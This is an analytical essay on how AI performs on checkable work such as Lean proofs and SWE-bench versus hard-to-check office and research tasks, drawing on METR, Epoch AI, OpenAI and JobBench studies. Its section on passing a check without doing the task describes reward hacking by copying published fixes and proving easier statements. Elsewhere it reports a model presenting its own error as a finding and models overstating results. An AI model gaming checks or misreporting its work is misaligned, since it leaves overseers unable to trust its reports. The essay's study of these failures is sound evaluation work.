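Mathematicians have found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof hard to learn from. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it (Landymore, 2026, *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved…*). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that "the paper is not written for humans", but thought it could help the field after some serious rewriting.

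The Riemann proof is even harder to read. Pagel cites Alpöge's estimate that a version people could read would run past 250,000 pages. Reading it at 50 pages every working day would take about 19 years. The archive contains only about 68 lines of Lean for each of those pages, so Lean's notation can't be the main reason for the length. To make the proof short enough to read, someone will have to simplify the argument or leave out most of the detail.

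Whether a passed check leaves out anything important depends on what mathematics is for. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis distinguishes "official" mathematics, which derives theorems from axioms, from "secret" mathematics, the intuition and mental techniques people use to find and understand them.

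Bessis gives an example from his own work. One of his best theorems was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the language to express it. Other mathematicians later built on the definitions, which appeared in a 700-page book. But he made his reputation by using one of them to prove a well-known conjecture. If Bessis is right, mathematicians have long rewarded the part of their work that Lean can check and undervalued the rest.

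Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, similarly contrasts two models of progress. On the "checklist" model, mathematics progresses by settling a list of major problems. On the "generative encounter" model, progress is open-ended and depends on human purposes and experience. The counts of solved problems, which make 2026 look extraordinary, measure progress on the checklist model.

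Terence Tao has criticised AI proofs on similar grounds. According to notes from his talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, he complained that they don't show what the key new idea was or what questions it opens up, and don't train anyone to solve such problems better. He foresaw a time when AI solves a problem people care about, but nobody understands the proof well enough to give a talk on it. The field would not progress, because nobody could use the proof. Tao thought better prompting could correct some of these defects, since many people stop once they have a solution and perhaps a Lean check mark.

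A good reply to this criticism is that a theorem once proved stays proved, and people can use it without understanding why it is true. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says he values mathematics for its consistency and its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilisation. For a century mathematicians have proved results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and those results no longer need the "if". Pagel points out that almost nobody doubted the hypothesis, which computers had confirmed for the first 12 trillion cases, but that evidence, though strong, was not a proof.

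Explanation can also come later, and for the Riemann proof it began within days. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into 14 components. The argument has one hard estimate about sums over prime numbers, which two better-understood steps turn into the hypothesis. Rubinstein used several AI models to write a 265-page working guide by 22 November, two days after the announcement. It deduces the hypothesis from an inequality, which it reduces to 13 further claims but doesn't prove. So the outline became clear quickly, but the hard part still had no human-readable proof. A shortened Lean proof by lsernau, *grh-lean*, followed, and Rubinstein's page lists a check of it dated 25 November.

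Buckmaster and Alpöge's first proof for the frictionless Euler equations, which needed an external force, passed Lean's check, but Buckmaster found the AI-written explanation barely readable. By 20 November, Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu had a readable proof of the stronger result without a force, also formalised in Lean. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, considered this proof the most "digested" of that day's three AI-assisted results and the Riemann proof the least.

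Explaining a proof takes time, and someone has to want to do it. Bessis once announced a theorem on a slide and hoped that a younger mathematician would work out the details. He later realised that claiming the result had removed the incentive for anyone to write it up. AI companies could create the same problem by claiming hundreds of theorems at once.

Mathlib's maintainers already have more code than they can review. The Next Web reports about 3,000 open proposed changes, and none of Anthropic's 13 million lines can enter the library as they stand. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is generally optimistic about AI but warns that a rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage if done poorly. The reply to Tao therefore depends partly on whether universities and journals give mathematicians enough credit for explaining proofs produced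 by other people or machines.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

A passed check leaves out even more with code. Most tests don't measure whether other programmers can understand the code, whether it fits the rest of the project, or how hard it will be to change.

SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the repair. A computer then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set failed before the original repair and should now pass, and the other passed before and should still pass. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people on each, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard part of model announcements.

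OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6 percent of the set, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and a further team confirmed any fault they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138:

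- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One original repair had fixed three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.
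- The remaining 5.1 percent had other faults.

OpenAI picked tasks that its model often failed, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4 percent of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16 percent of the 500 were faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5 to 10 percent. A model that solved everything except those 82 tasks would score 83.6 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9, so faulty tests could have caused most of the remaining failures.

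The second problem was contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or their answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench's projects are public, and AI developers commonly train on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that the project had added this setting in a later version.

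OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the description for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

Faulty tests lower a model's score and contamination raises it, but the two effects don't simply cancel out. A model that remembers the original repair can pass even an unfair test, so memory may help most on the tasks with the worst tests. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead and found that contamination there was rarer and milder.

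### Would the project accept the code?

METR (2026) tested whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified would be good enough for the projects the tasks came from. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

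Maintainers can disagree about what is acceptable, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. The standard error was 2.7 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

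Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or did not properly fix the problem. These failures are the most worrying because the tests were supposed to check that behaviour. Code quality improved considerably in newer Claude models, while GPT-5 was weaker in this area.

METR does not claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automatic tools, though METR made the task easier for the models by not requiring them to write tests. Newer models may well do better.

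The study gives only weak evidence about whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

An earlier METR study used 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code. Its tasks were much harder, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The two studies' results are therefore not directly comparable. The later study probably provides little evidence about large changes, where design decisions matter more.

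METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit, which seems to conflict with this result, looked at especially difficult tasks and asked whether their tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted actual rejections of valid patches in a small sample.

### Passing a check without doing the task

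Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task as intended. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports a simple case in which agents could look up the published repair in a project's saved history or online. An agent that copies this repair passes every test and may submit excellent code, but its score doesn't measure whether it can find and fix a fault. Contamination has a similar effect, but the model learned the answer in training instead of looking it up during the task.

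CAIS hid the old history and blocked access to the site where the projects are published. It did not change the tests, which had correctly shown that the code worked but could not show how the agent had obtained it. CAIS warned that its fixes might not be comprehensive and that more capable models could find other ways to game the benchmark.

Such shortcuts do more damage in training than in measurement. RLVR reinforces whatever passed, so a model that happens on a shortcut will use it more often. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell.

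A result is "verifiable" if a computer can apply the scoring rule, even if the rule can be gamed. Lean is much harder to game than a test suite, because a false proof has to exploit a bug, and using several independent checkers makes that very difficult. The statement being proved is more vulnerable. An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof can pass by proving something easier than what people asked for, either by mistake or because training has rewarded it for doing so. The Riemann proof was well protected against this because people had written and vetted the statement beforehand. When a new theorem needs thousands of lines of new definitions, someone still has to read them to check that the theorem is the one people asked for.

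## How does AI perform on work that is hard to check?

When people judge the work, AI models do worse than their results in mathematics and code suggest. In the autumn of 2026, the best models could do a large part of many office and research tasks, but seldom well enough for an employer to accept the result without corrections. Scores on several of these tasks were rising quickly. Much of the evidence comes from organisations that tested models on their own kind of work, so it covers AI research far better than teaching or care work.

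### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known measure of AI performance on checkable work is METR's time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish.

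*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals, averaging about five years of experience, to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable times for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

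The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the model's chance of success as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the 50 percent time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80 percent time horizon, which is

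$$h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time can be far shorter than h, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 12 hours and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, is 0.6, the model reaches 80 percent only on tasks of up to about 70 minutes. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March 2026, were close to these values.

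A horizon is an average over quite different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The exact figures are uncertain. The suite METR used in March had only about 230 tasks, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction. Excluding the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about seven. The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that four in five individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

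The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for noise in the times people took to complete tasks and for people who tried a task and failed. Systematic errors in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

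Progress can be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

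By May 2026, METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore added longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In November they reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model of March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

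METR is cautious about generalizing from such results. Its tasks are self-contained, come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have success criteria that a computer can check. Its human testers also start without background knowledge, like new employees, so someone who already knew the project would often be faster. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of by an algorithm.

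### Judging arguments and designing evaluations

Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on tasks with no automatic check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

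The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, where models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The bar is probably lower than what makes an evaluation useful, so an evaluation can be competent enough to pass and still not be worth running. That would explain how the best models improved a great deal in a year and still produced nothing that METR wanted to use.

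Designing an evaluation is a good test of judgement because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring. METR's researchers also design evaluations themselves, so they can presumably judge the work well. But the scores depend on one organisation's standards, and another group might have found some of the designs useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

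### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested models on the work its staff do. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his tasks over to AI, which failed all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) turned his experiment into a regular test in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The tasks fall into five categories and include designing graphics and planning research projects. A model has to find the context it needs and use the right tools. People grade its work with a rubric based on what Epoch AI expects of an employee.

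In October the two best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. Hong and colleagues stress that 65 percent is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it.

The score also doesn't mean that models are two-thirds of the way to doing the job, since the criteria they met may have been the easy ones. For instance, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic check might have confirmed that the code ran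 and that the 22 percent figure was correct, but missed that the conclusion was wrong.

Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that require judgement or learning from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to work from but produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a staff designer made a simple one.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with six newer models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored about 82 percent. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre, though. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also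 preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may be unreliable graders of this kind of work.

The two models produced work of clearly different quality, 17 points apart, although they are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The index would therefore have been little help to an employer choosing between them. It had matched the staff tasks better a month earlier, in October, when GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on those tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that pair index scores of 166 and 164, an equally small gap.

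Epoch AI chooses the tasks, sets the standard and grades the results, so another employer might rank the models differently. For instance, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, though Kan and colleagues consider it bad at software engineering.

### Tasks that researchers hand to AI

OpenAI's figures come from everyday work instead of a test. In *The jagged frontier*, a November 2026 sequel to its earlier report on research acceleration, OpenAI estimated how often coding agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task, sorted by how long OpenAI estimated a person would need:

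| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's curve can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. If the typical tasks in the two bands take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50 percent horizon would be about 50 minutes for March and about 2.2 hours for October. It would have doubled roughly every five months, more slowly than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. This is only an estimate because each curve runs through just two points.

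The two-hour figure here and METR's 27-hour figure measure different things. METR's is for the best public models on self-contained tasks, while OpenAI's comes from whatever work its researchers needed done, often in the middle of a larger project. The mix of tasks can also change as models improve. Researchers will give an agent harder work as they come to trust it, which lowers its success rate, and will stop giving it tasks they have learned it fails, which raises the rate. OpenAI's figures are therefore a better measure of how useful agents were in practice than of a fixed ability.

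Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the same figures and OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

Checkability alone doesn't explain this order. Inference code is easy to check, because a computer can test its output and measure its speed. Monitoring a training run takes more judgement about whether something has gone wrong. But monitoring probably consists of many similar and fairly simple decisions, while inference code has to fit into a large system that the agent may not fully understand. The difficulty of a task and how much an agent needs to know about its surroundings evidently matter too.

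OpenAI described its "automated research intern" as able to do some tasks lasting days under human direction. The percentages measure how often agents succeed alone, so such a system may still fail about two-thirds of tasks that take four to eight hours. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The figure doesn't show how much help each change needed, which could range from a one-line correction to a redesign. The company also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, which suggests that writing code had not been the main constraint on its research.

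### Can AI do open-ended research?

A researcher has to choose an approach as well as carry it out. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by asking two models to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a method that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

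The models did badly in this experiment even though a computer can easily measure how well a training method works. An automatic score can show which of two ideas is better, but the models still had to come up with a good idea, and testing a training method takes far more computing than running a test suite. The models' write-ups also overstated the results, which would have misled anyone who read only the summary. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether models can invent one.

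In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that researchers had already studied but not published on. The agents did all the engineering themselves, and the original researchers then reviewed the work and rejected both results.

Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different approach to it harshly. But Epoch AI saw a similar split between engineering and judgement on its staff tasks. Agents could build and run experiments, but made mistakes in deciding which ones to run and interpreting the results.

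### Lawyers, managers, reporters

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with that of an expert in the same occupation, without knowing which is which. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the leading GDPval scores were above 70 percent and approaching the benchmark's ceiling.

GDPval gives models an easier starting point, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with the failures at Epoch AI. Li and colleagues point out that GDPval tasks come with fairly clean and complete materials. In one task for reporters, the model receives a packet of sources and has to produce an edited article. In the corresponding JobBench task, the agent has to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance and health records, find where pollution exceeded the limits, and identify the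 communities at risk before it writes anything.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary employment because it tests agents on complete freelance projects, and people judge whether a client would accept the result. Li and colleagues object that the index and GDPval both measure which valuable work AI could take over. They used a survey of more than 1,500 workers to build JobBench around the work that people would like to hand over. JobBench has 130 tasks from 35 occupations, and half of the tasks are in an easier set.

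An AI model grades agents' work on each JobBench task against an average of about 36 yes-or-no criteria. The criteria form chains, and an agent earns credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. If a chain had four criteria and an agent met each of them 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the chain only 66 percent of the time. JobBench scores are therefore lower than they would be if each criterion earned credit separately. Li and colleagues checked the grader against a stronger model, and the two graders' scores differed by no more than 0.7 percent.

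These are the scores of the two best models on the harder set:

| Occupational group | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and media | 64.2 | 50.2 |
| Office administration | 47.8 | 42.6 |
| Architecture and engineering | 46.6 | 40.9 |
| Business and finance | 46.1 | 47.7 |
| Computing and mathematics | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| Management | 38.8 | 30.5 |
| All occupations | 45.9 | 42.7 |

Management ranked last for both models, and computing and mathematics ranked second to last. This suggests that models' strength in computing depends on the kind of task, and that they do no better there than in other fields when they have to reconcile conflicting documents and write up their findings. However, the computing tasks may have been harder than the others, and with 65 tasks for 35 occupations, each group contains too few for small differences to mean much.

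JobBench is weighted towards work that is fairly easy to check. Li and colleagues kept only duties that an agent could do digitally and a grader could evaluate, and they tied each criterion to a number, a reasoning step or a documented professional judgement. They also dropped tasks if the agents they tried collectively failed too many criteria. This makes the grading more reliable but leaves out work on which experts reasonably disagree.

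There is very little evidence on management, teaching and care. Only 1.4 percent of the examples in the agent benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied came from management. JobBench has so few education tasks that it reports them together with sales, law and science, and none of its ten occupational groups covers health or personal care. HealthBench uses conversations to test medical advice, which is only part of care. The effects of a manager's decision or a year of teaching may also take months or years to appear, so even hiring many expert graders would not produce quick results.

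### Naam's case against the benchmark forecasts

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that time horizons from benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. METR hasn't measured every model, so Naam estimates time horizons from ECI scores and compares them with the figures from OpenAI and Google at a success rate of 80 percent. For the same models, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the original version of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, the ratios are 111 and 114.

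Naam's largest ratios come from the best model available on 1 September, which had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times that for Google, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's October percentages gives about 16 minutes at 80 percent success, so Naam's figure for OpenAI is plausible. But both numbers depend on extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

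Naam attributes the gap to how benchmarks are designed. Benchmark makers need tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, so they choose clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work. METR largely agrees and gives similar warnings about its own measurements, but the two disagree about how large the gap is and what it means for forecasts.

One of three objections Naam addresses in an addendum is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. This objection has some force. Kinniment and colleagues' 27 hours in November was a horizon at 50 percent success. The 80 percent horizon has to be shorter, and for Opus 4.6 it was about a tenth as long. At that ratio, a 27-hour model would have an 80 percent horizon of a little under three hours, about 13 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That is still a large gap, but only a tenth of the one Naam found with the ECI estimate.

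Another objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible, so no agent could reach 80 percent overall. As a rough estimate from OpenAI's October figures, if a tenth of the tasks were impossible and METR's curve held for the rest, the 80 percent horizon on the possible tasks would be about 26 minutes instead of 16. If a quarter were impossible, it would be about an hour. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain most of it.

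Anthropic may also be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam uses. Fable 5.2's lead on Epoch AI's staff tasks gives this some support, although it too failed to meet the employee standard. Better evidence exists but is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. According to Newsroom America, METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants companies to compete in publishing such data.

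Some of the gap also comes from comparing different measures of human time. METR times people who are new to a task. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a task OpenAI rates at two hours may take METR's participants much longer. The internal horizons would then look short even if the agents were equally capable in both settings.

Naam's argument is strongest against the idea that a 27-hour benchmark horizon means AI can be left alone with three days of office work, and weaker as a forecast of slow progress. He finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, but success on the longer tasks nearly tripled between March and October. An agent can get much better at long tasks while still making occasional mistakes on short ones, and the 80 percent horizon is especially sensitive to those mistakes.

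### Low scores that are rising

A low score and a slow rate of improvement are separate things, and most of the measures that can be followed over time have risen quickly:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| JobBench, Anthropic's Opus models | 21.9 (Opus 4) | 45.9 (Opus 4.7) |
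| Epoch AI's staff tasks, Anthropic | 65% (Fable 5.1) | about 82% (Fable 5.2) |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks, OpenAI | 65% (GPT-6 Astra) | 65% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| METR's evaluation design | "clearly below the bar" | "borderline above the bar" |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the exception on the staff tasks, scoring no higher than its predecessor, while Anthropic's new model gained 17 points. If the tasks and grading stayed the same, a new release can evidently bring a large improvement or none. With only two rounds of testing, neither result establishes a trend.

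These rates can't be compared directly with METR's doubling time, because a percentage has to level off as it nears 100, while a time horizon can keep doubling. The last few points may also be the hardest to gain, if they depend on the criteria that require the most judgement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Each new data point requires experts to grade more work by the same standard they used the year before.

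An average over a changing set of tasks can also hide progress. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. The finding that no model met the employee standard on any task therefore applies only to the remaining tasks.

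## Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to the rest?

Scores on hard-to-check work are rising, but it is unclear from the scores alone whether training on code and mathematics is making models better at everything or developers are training them separately for office work and research. If the gains carry over, a proof of a famous conjecture is a reason to expect better legal work before long; otherwise, it is mainly a reason to expect more proofs. According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review considers this the central question about METR's latest results.

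### An early sign or a special case?

On one view, gains on checkable tasks are an early sign of general ability. A model that learns to prove theorems has to plan, keep track of a long argument, notice its mistakes and try another approach, all of which would also help a lawyer or a manager. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began checking its own work during training on checkable tasks. If this view is right, breakthroughs would appear first in code and mathematics because those are the easiest fields in which to train models and measure their progress.

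Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, supports this view with the company's own data. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic reports that everything it can measure has followed the same curve, including "squishier" things such as code quality. It suggests that research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile problems and approaches, may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes.

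Anthropic also tried to measure taste. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and had them propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64 percent. Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, so 64 percent doesn't mean the model has better judgement than the researchers. The increase is more informative, but Claude did the grading here and for the coding tasks, and newer models may just be better at writing answers that Claude rates highly.

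METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for the same pattern across fields. Time horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and programming were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind, as one would expect if gains in code and mathematics were an early sign of gains elsewhere. The horizon for self-driving doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months. But as METR points out, benchmarks are nearly always easy to score, so the comparison covers many subjects but hardly any work that is hard to check.

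The opposing view is that code and mathematics are a special case that training has favoured, since RLVR does not reward tact or a sense of what matters. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, adds that easy checks also help while the model is working. An agent can write tests, run them, fix what fails and carry on for days, so its bad decisions rarely ruin the result. The post estimates that time horizons on large software tasks of this kind, if they need few new ideas, are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, whereas its author had expected a factor of four.

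If this is right, part of the lead in programming can't carry over to other work, because it comes from programming itself rather than from the model. An agent drafting a contract has no test to run after each clause, however much it has learned from code.

Redwood Research also reports that taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities and don't seem to generalise well between fields. It suggests this is because they come mostly from a model's initial training on text, which may be progressing two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. These are one heavy user's impressions, not measurements. He also nearly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30 percent, so gains in a special case can still have large consequences.

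### Training on mathematics, testing on conversation

One way to compare the two views is to train a model only on checkable tasks and then test it on others. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where and What to Reward?* with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model that had not yet been trained as a chatbot. They varied the questions and the reward separately. The questions came from competition mathematics, a mostly scientific collection, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from an automatic check of the final answer or from a reward model that scored the whole response without seeing a correct answer. Each run used 5,000 questions and the same training method.

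Two of their tests measure conversation. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult requests like those people make to chatbots. A judge compares the model's answer to each request with one from an early version of GPT-4, and the score is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval 2 works similarly but corrects for answer length. Another Alibaba model, Qwen2-72B, judged both tests. MATH500 and HumanEval test mathematics and programming.

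| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics alone improved chat scores considerably, though how much depended on the test. It raised the Arena-Hard score by 37.7 points, which was 71 percent of the gain from training on chat. On AlpacaEval 2, the share was 45 percent.

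Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, trained by other researchers on 46 times as many questions with checked answers, scored 65.0 on Arena-Hard, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. This favours the special-case view, since the gains from training on checked answers apparently levelled off well below the score that training with a reward model could reach.

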